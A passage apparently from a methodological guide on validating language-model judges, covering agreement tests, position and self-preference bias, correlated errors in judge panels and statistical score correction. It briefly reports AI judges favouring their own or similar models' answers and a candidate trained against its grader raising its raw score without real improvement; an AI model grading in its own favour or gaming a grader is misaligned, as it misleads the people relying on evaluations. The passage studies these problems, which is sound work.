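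Switching from forced choice to sets can greatly change the ranking of judges. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of eight judges under forced choice and Mistral Small came second to last. Under the sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about a system's outputs. In the final version, with 11 tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their method selects. The typical gap is smaller. The models are now old, but newer judges won't fix the problem because it comes from the labels.

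None of this helps much when a question has a single right answer. If two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, at least one of them is wrong, and a "both" option would let them avoid finding out who. Drozdov and colleagues instead included only legal questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out strategy, negotiation and much else that lawyers do.

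### Whether a judge may replace a person

Kappa and J don't tell anyone how high is high enough. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing the judge with people doing the same job. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and it works as follows:

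1. Set one annotator aside, say Ana. For each item, find the share of the other annotators who agree with Ana and the share who agree with the judge.
2. Count the items on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the items on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of items is significantly greater than Ana's share minus a margin, ε. The margin is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
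4. Do the same for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items, the judge matches the others better than Ana on 15, Ana matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 73. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and Ana's is 85%. With a margin of 0.1, the judge wins (p ≈ 0.007). With no margin it doesn't win (p ≈ 0.28), even though it did slightly better than Ana. The margin can decide the result, so evaluators should choose it before they look at the data.

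Calderon and colleagues tested six models as judges on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. A judge passes if it resembles the group of human annotators about as well as a typical member does. Passing doesn't show that the group's labels are good, so a judge that can replace a crowd worker may still be no substitute for a doctor.

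The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than 10%.

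They applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every type of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs, and the judge passed in 71 of them (35%). Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), although some of the increase may come from choosing the prompt after seeing the results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

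Results varied by task more than the average pass rate might suggest, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about loneliness. People agreed very well on the loneliness dataset, with a score of 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters). Swapping in even the best judge lowered the score to 0.61.

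Passing the test is almost no evidence that a judge is good when people barely agree among themselves. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when agreement was lower. They recommend running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges with reference labels so far. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. For each judgment, the judge saw two responses and picked the better one.

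The benchmarks differ in what the reference labels mean. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with people's preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 items in which the label records which response is objectively correct, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Here are six of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa | Repeatability | Position bias |
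|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Repeatability is the judge's agreement with itself when it grades the same items again. Position bias is how far the share of wins for responses in one position is from one half. Both columns show results on MT-Bench.

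On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. With three equally common labels (first response, second response, tie), chance agreement is about a third, so a raw agreement of 85% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, whereas the reported kappas for such judges are around 0.48.

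Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them, and judges seem bad at predicting when people will see no difference. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged about 10 points, roughly what chance correction alone would produce. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but anyone who sees "85% agreement" on MT-Bench should also check how ties were handled.

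The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three. Part of this is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, but Llama's fall is much too large to be explained that way. Llama predicted which answer people would prefer on MT-Bench about as well as the leaders did, but was not much better than chance at identifying the correct answer on JudgeBench.

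Two judges combined near-perfect repeatability with strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, but with each pair shown in both orders, one position won roughly 69% of the time instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable, so this combination isn't really the paradox that Norman and colleagues call it. Measuring repeatability is a useful check for instability, but high repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. It is even less informative here because they ran the judges at a setting meant to minimise randomness.

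The study also found high agreement for two current judges on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.84, both with raw agreement of about 96%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 0.31. Norman and colleagues had switched off or restricted the reasoning that several of the newer judges normally do before answering, so their usual performance may well be better. Length bias was very small in all 21 judges, though the study used only one set of instructions.

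But picking the better of two responses is easier than judging one alone, because the judge can use any difference between them. Kappas above 0.84 on such comparisons are therefore compatible with the J of 0.58 that Claude Opus 5.5 got when grading single answers about solar cells without a reference answer.

### How two benchmarks validated their judges

A grader's agreement with experts is easier to interpret alongside the experts' agreement with each other. For MT-Bench, Calderon and colleagues calculated the agreement among expert voters in a sample of 120 comparisons and found a kappa of 0.49 (strictly Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters). The best judge's kappa was 0.51. The samples differ, so which number is higher means little, but the experts would not have scored much higher than the judges did.

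| Comparison | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, 341 criteria | 87.4% (kappa 0.72) | 83.4% (kappa 0.64) |
| Legal Research Bench, 45 whole answers | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 87.9% (kappa 0.74) |
| BusinessCaseBench, ten answers, scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| MT-Bench, preferences, best of 21 judges | kappa 0.51 | kappa 0.49 |

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 exceeds the human baseline on single criteria, but the judge and the attorneys were apparently not measured in quite the same way. The judge's 87.4% is its agreement with the majority of three attorneys, which is less noisy than any one attorney's label. The human baseline of 83.4% is apparently the agreement between pairs of attorneys (this is how the paper's table defines it, though the text describes it as agreement with the majority).

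If it is the pairwise figure, the attorneys must have split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria. Each attorney then matched the majority about 92% of the time. That is higher than the judge's figure, but it is inflated because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority. A fairer comparison would use the judge's agreement with individual attorneys, which, given the published figures, must lie between roughly 79% and 87%, depending on how the judge voted on the criteria that split the attorneys. So GPT-5.4 seems to be about as good as an attorney at this, and it may or may not be better.

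The choice between the three judges is also instructive. Converted into the measures used here, the results were:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Criteria passed (attorneys: 67.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 61.0% |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, which has the lowest J, because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. This is sensible for a benchmark that publishes raw scores, but the errors cancel only for candidates about as good as those in this comparison. If the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would pass 82% of the criteria for a candidate that truly met 90% of them, and 46% for one that met 40%. Someone who plans to correct the scores would do better with the grader that has the highest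 J, although the differences in J here are small enough to be noise, since specificity was estimated from only about 110 criteria that the attorneys marked as failed.

Legal Research Bench counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so small errors could add up. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and its errors were independent, it would wrongly fail more than half of all perfect answers with eight criteria. Agreement on whole answers was 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71, which suggests that the errors cluster in a few answers instead. The results for single criteria could not have shown this, which is a good reason to validate a grader on the same unit that the benchmark reports.

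The evidence for BusinessCaseBench is much more limited. Its agreement figures come from ten answers, each marked by three people, so the gap between 40% and 46.7% is only two comparisons out of 30. The human figure is low partly because the annotators wrote their own checklists, which differed in length by 3.6 items on average. For one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

The judge also scored answers 6.4 points higher than the annotators on average, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs. Patel and colleagues say this supports using the scores to track relative progress but doesn't establish exact agreement. That seems about right for their largest result, a 23-point gain from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, unless the judge is far more lenient towards newer models. The comparison can't support much about the 1.2-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because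 ten answers are too few to show whether the judge is equally lenient towards both.

### Is agreement between experts an upper limit?

A grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, although people often treat the experts' agreement as a ceiling. If two attorneys agree 83% of the time, a grader can still do better than 83%, and one that reaches 83% is not necessarily as good as it can be.

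Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time. A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 90% of the time. That is 8 points above the agreement between experts, the supposed ceiling. A grader that agreed with an expert only 82% of the time would be no more accurate than one of the experts.

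The real results fit this. A judge passed the AltRA test in 71 pairings, and in 49 of them, replacing a person with the judge raised the group's agreement. One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10H, also comes with original labels, and measured against these, people labelled the photographs with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

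Expert disagreement does limit how much anyone can demonstrate about a grader with a given set of labels. When the labels are poor, good and mediocre graders are hard to tell apart. In the example above, a perfect grader scores 90% against one expert, and the missing 10 points look exactly like grader errors. Against the majority of three experts it scores about 97%, so using more experts reduces this uncertainty.

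MT-Bench may be a case of this. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 there, and anyone relying on that benchmark would have concluded that two years of development had done nothing for OpenAI's models as judges. On JudgeBench, with its objective labels, the same three models scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. (It is also possible that the newer models are better at recognising correct answers and no better at predicting what people like.)

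Adding experts improves a label only if their mistakes are independent. If the same persuasive wrong answer fools all of them, the majority label will be wrong however many experts there are. A judge that makes the same mistake will then agree with the label more than a judge that gets the answer right. High agreement therefore doesn't by itself limit how biased a grader can be. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models is a limitation of every test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, worse-than-human judges still passed their test less than 5% of the time, but that result depends on the kind of bias they chose to simulate.

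Experts who have more time, or can run the code and look up the sources, will make fewer of the same mistakes as the grader. Evaluators can also plant errors and check whether the grader finds them, which requires no expert labels.

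## Testing the grader for systematic errors

Some grader errors show up without expert labels. If adding a few blank lines to an output changes the grader's verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The same is true if reversing the output's conclusion leaves the verdict unchanged.

### Five tests that need no expert labels

All five tests start from outputs that the grader has already marked, ideally from the candidates it will be used on.

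| Test | What to do | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Show the same two answers as A–B and as B–A | If the winner changes, position or chance decided it |
| Repetition | Send exactly the same call several times | Changed verdicts are random noise |
| Rewriting | Change the layout or wording but keep the content | Changes beyond the repetition rate are a response to presentation |
| Padding | Add text that contributes nothing | Higher scores show that the grader rewards length |
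| Planted error | Put one known mistake into a good output | An unchanged verdict shows that the grader misses this kind of mistake |

Repetition is a sensible first test because it provides the baseline for the others. If 5% of verdicts change when the same input is graded again, and 6% change after reformatting, the formatting has little effect. Of the five tests, only the planted error is sure to catch a grader that accepts everything.

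Swapping the order of the two answers can separate position bias from noise. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p regardless of where it appears, two independent calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments from four families of 2024 open-weight models, in which 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when the order changed. The rate for Gemma 2 was 78.8%, so that judge was largely following position.

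Better judges do this less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, and the small model was also much more easily swayed by padding. (Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in their best judge.)

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. This cancels the advantage of position but also discards information. In Awuni and colleagues' study, more than half of the judges' comparisons became ties this way.

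### Repeating the same call

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the 50 verdicts differed from the most common one. This flip rate averaged 23.6% in about half of the tasks and 2.9% in the rest.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Paraphrasing the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

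These judges are small, old models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The judges' scores for them averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many of the tasks may have had no right verdict. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers across the 50 calls, so the flip rate reflects both random noise and position bias. This may partly explain why some verdicts still flipped at temperature zero.

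A single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and a vote needed 11 calls to reach 95%. Yagubyan therefore recommends at least ten calls per comparison. This is reasonable when an individual verdict matters, such as whether a model has solved a particular problem.

For a benchmark average, most of those calls would be better used on new items, because random flips partly cancel across items. With a 13.6% flip rate, the win rate on the same 100 comparisons varies between runs of the judge with a standard deviation of at most √(0.136 × 0.864 / 100), or 3.4 percentage points. With 1,000 comparisons, it is about 1.1 points. A single run on 100 close comparisons therefore can't establish a 3-point lead. If new items are available, judging ten times as many items once each is better than judging the same items ten times, because it also averages out luck in the choice of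 items.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

RAND, a US research institution, has published a free tool that automates most of these tests. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe how it works:

1. The tool takes outputs and their labels from an existing benchmark.
2. A language model rewrites each output, for instance by changing its spacing, paraphrasing it, lengthening it or reversing what its verdict should be.
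3. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.
4. The judge marks the rewrites, and the tool reports how often its verdict matches the expected one.

They tried it with four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, PERSUADE consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm covers harmful multi-step tasks. The table shows each judge's average across the tests.

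| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% |

None of the four judges was reliable on every test. Llama 4 Maverick did best overall, although it was the cheapest. Each test had only about 10 to 16 items, so the results are imprecise. A judge that passes 8 items out of 10 could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

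Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout did more damage than changes in wording. On the essays, judges matched the expected label 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% of the time after paraphrasing. But they matched it only 37.5% of the time on unchanged copies, so layout can't be the main reason for the low scores. The tool compares verdicts with the expected label, so a judge that disagreed with the label from the start will fail even if its verdicts are consistent. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes. Judges matched the label 83% of the time on unchanged copies, 73% to 83% after layout changes and 57.5% after paraphrasing.

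Such a test should therefore compare the judge's verdict on the rewrite with its verdict on the original. This isolates the effect of the rewrite and doesn't require the benchmark's labels.

### Planting a single error

For AgentHarm, the tool edited 16 transcripts so that each would break a rule. People had to correct 14 of them before the judges were tested, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits, so planted errors need checking too. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each.

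Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on the grader for *MTVA-Bench*, a benchmark for language models that handle phone calls for companies. The grader combines ordinary code with Claude Opus 5 as judge. The researchers wrote nine pairs of transcripts, and the two transcripts in each pair differed in one behaviour. In one pair, the model in the flawed version acts without the caller's consent. In another, it claims success after an operation has failed.

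The grader marked every transcript three times. It gave the expected label in all 36 checks of whether the task was done properly, and the expected rating all 15 times for the five flawed conversations. Two of the 15 ratings for clean versions were one point off. Without the clean versions, a grader that failed everything would pass the test.

This gives the grader's specificity only for errors that somebody thought to plant, and Mishra and colleagues don't treat it as a measure of overall accuracy. A candidate's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if the candidate was trained against the grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such training can raise a model's raw score without raising its true score.

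The planted errors also revealed some leakage between criteria. Five of the 12 ratings they did not target changed anyway, although one mistake can legitimately affect two criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related problem by having judges score five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The criterion scores left 26% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. These judges are old, but the check requires no extra grading when a judge already produces both kinds of score.

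### Self-preference

A judge may score answers from its own model or related models too highly. Like the judge-and-candidate biases that Anand measured, this bias doesn't average out over more items.

How often a judge prefers answers from its own model or family can be a misleading measure of bias, because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. Awuni and colleagues had judges compare answers from four model families. Each judge's own family was represented by a model of a different size, so no judge saw its own outputs. Measured by how much more each judge supported its own family than the other families, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points). These figures mostly reflected the quality of the answers, with which they correlated at 0.95.

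The solution is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded figures. All four families now show a bias, and Yi's is as large as Qwen's. The average bias is 6.7 points, whereas the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.1 points.

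*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

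Holding the answer fixed removes differences in quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that considers thorough, heavily referenced answers best will write them and also rank them highly, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. Those answers may in fact be the best, but Ansari and colleagues had no expert rankings that could settle this.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway, then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. If the judge votes for the other model's answer just as often, it is poor at judging that question rather than favoring its own answers.

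Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers 28% of the time and for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. But Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points on the same problems, and on a multiple-choice exam the remaining bias grew with model size within the Qwen family, from 3 points to 19.

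Poor judging probably can't explain why all eight models in the study by Ansari and colleagues were biased in favour of their own answers. An uncertain judge ranks answers more randomly, which pulls its own answer towards the middle of the list, so the models that wrote the best answers would have seemed biased against themselves. The judges either liked their own style or had their own standards for a good answer, and the study can't show which.

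The cause is also disputed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in a same-family answer as in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges assessed selections made by models, which carried no trace of the models' writing style. Self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. This is evidence against familiarity as the cause, unless judges respond specifically to familiar wording. Labels saying whose work it was biased the judges in that study, but Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names to judges slightly reduced their self-preference.

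An evaluator can avoid the problem without resolving any of this. If a candidate model scores noticeably higher with a judge from its own family, a judge from a different family is the safer choice.

### Shared mistakes

An outside judge can still make the same mistakes as the candidate. Without a reference answer, a judge compares the output with the answer it would have given. Suppose a candidate gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge would make the same mistake on 100 of them. If it accepts those 100 answers, it can reject at most 200 of the 300 wrong ones, which limits its specificity to 67% however many times the call is repeated.

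Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They used 8,707 questions from the exam MMLU-Pro, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. From the multiple-choice answers, they measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa and is 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracies would imply. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without a reference answer.

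As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Every judge's scores still correlated with a model's similarity to the judge after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because no one knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

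In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a stronger judge will make fewer mistakes, but it will share a larger proportion of them with the model it is grading.

### Why five judges add little to one

Like a panel of experts, a panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of that of a single vote. The panel is therefore worth

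effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) measured φ for nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their average φ was 0.39. Five judges with that average are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.39), or about 1.95, independent judges. Adding more such judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

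What this means for accuracy is easier to see with five invented judges who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 83.5% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| Error rate when all five agree | 0.1% | 6.2% |

The last column uses the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes. Yang and colleagues found that, for panels made of repeated calls to one judge, the model predicted accuracy to within 2 points. With correlated errors, the four extra judges raise accuracy from 80% to 83.5%.

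Kohli's real panel did no better than this. All nine judges together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. A judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, often about an ambiguous sentence. However, φ was slightly higher (0.44) on RewardBench, where the labels are clearer.

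Using judges from different developers didn't help much. The Claude and Gemini judges had an error correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Calling the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.94 between repeated calls to Qwen3 models, and the smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one call to 48.2% with five.

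Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, 21 combinations of judge and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Using a panel also avoids having to identify the best single judge, which is hard without expert labels, and a mixed panel reduces the effect of any one member's self-preference. The average error correlation in that study was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same judge. At a correlation of 0.34, three judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to 2.9.

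## Correcting a score for known grader error

A grader that is often wrong about single outputs can still give a good estimate of the average, provided we know how often it is wrong in each direction. The raw score depends on the true score through a straight line, so we can solve for the true score:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, with a confidence interval and a rule for dividing the expert labels.

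Suppose a grader accepts 780 of a candidate's 1,000 outputs. On a separate calibration set, it accepted 90 of 100 outputs that experts called correct and rejected 70 of 100 they called incorrect. Its sensitivity is therefore about 0.9, its specificity about 0.7 and its J about 0.6. The corrected score is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 0.80.

The formula can give impossible answers. With these error rates, it would correct a raw score of 95% to 108% and one of 25% to −8%. Lee and colleagues set such results to 100% or 0%. A raw score far outside the range that the error rates allow is a sign that those rates are wrong for this candidate.

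### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected score of 0.80 relies on three estimates, and each adds some error. If s is the corrected score, n the number of graded outputs, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled correct and incorrect outputs, the standard error is

(1/J) × √[ raw(1 − raw)/n + s² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ ]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The table shows how wide it would be in the example if only one of the three estimates were uncertain:

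| Uncertain estimate | Based on | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1,000 outputs | ±4.3 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 correct outputs | ±7.8 |
| Specificity | 100 incorrect outputs | ±3.0 |
| All three together | | ±9.4 |

Sensitivity matters most here because it measures how the grader treats correct outputs, and about 80% of the candidate's outputs are correct. For a weak candidate, specificity would matter most. Dividing by J makes every error 1.67 times larger.

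Grading more outputs reduces only the first of these errors. With unlimited outputs, the margin would still be 8.4 points.

To make the interval more reliable when there are few labels, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two error-rate estimates, adding about two of each to the raw score, and shifting the centre slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 71% to 91%, compared with 71% to 89% for the simple formula. They simulated these error rates and sample sizes 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores, and the adjusted interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true scores where the grader's errors nearly cancel.

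### Dividing the labels between correct and incorrect outputs

An even split of the 200 labels is not the best one, since the uncertainty in sensitivity does more damage. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for graders with low error rates:

incorrect outputs / correct outputs ≈ (1/raw − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, the ratio of incorrect to correct outputs is 0.49, or about 66 incorrect outputs and 134 correct ones. Because the error rates aren't known in advance, the paper suggests starting with a pilot of, say, ten outputs of each kind and using it to plan the rest.

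The uncertainty falls only slightly in this case, from ±9.4 points to ±8.8. A plain random sample of the candidate's own outputs, with about 160 correct and 40 incorrect, would give ±8.9.

The rule is also hard to follow exactly, because an expert has to label an output to find out whether it is correct. For a candidate that is right 80% of the time, finding 100 incorrect outputs takes about 500 labels. The rule is therefore most useful for choosing among outputs that are already labelled. Looking for incorrect outputs only among those the grader rejected ruins the estimate, because the grader caught every incorrect output found that way and its specificity would appear to be 100%.

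### The same labels without the grader

Suppose the experts had ignored the grader and labelled a random sample of 200 of the candidate's outputs. If they called 160 correct, the estimate would be 80% with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 5.5 points. This is much narrower than the 9.4-point margin from using 200 labels to correct 1,000 grader verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would need more than 1,100 labels, split evenly, to match the 5.5-point margin.

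The grader's verdicts add information, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. When we choose 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the labels give no direct evidence of how often the candidate is right. That evidence has to come from the grader's verdicts, which are a poor source when J is 0.6. Even when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the candidate's work, the estimator ignores the share of them that is correct.

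Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the grader still helps. With unlimited grader verdicts, it amounts to a correlation of at least 0.71 between the grader's verdicts and the experts' labels, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. In the example, the correlation is 0.58. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for there to be any true score at which the Rogan–Gladen estimator beats direct labelling. If both are 90%, it does so for true scores between 17% and 83%. None of their seven judges on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest.

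A noisy correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate in 100 random splits of the Arena data, with a tenth of the data labelled. The table shows how often the estimated ranking exactly matched the one from human votes:

| Judge | Share labelled | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
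| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the chatbots in nearly the right order, and the correction mostly added noise. Applying one pair of error rates to every chatbot would have kept that order, so the ranking must have got worse because the rates were estimated separately for each chatbot, with too few labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

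The obvious improvement is to use the labels both as direct evidence about the candidate and as a check on the grader. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to do this, usually called PPI. The paper was written for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements, of protein structures for example, but the method applies equally well to grading.

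The experts label a random sample of the candidate's outputs, and the grader marks both those and many others. Then

PPI estimate = grader's average on the unlabelled outputs − (grader's average − experts' average on the labelled outputs)

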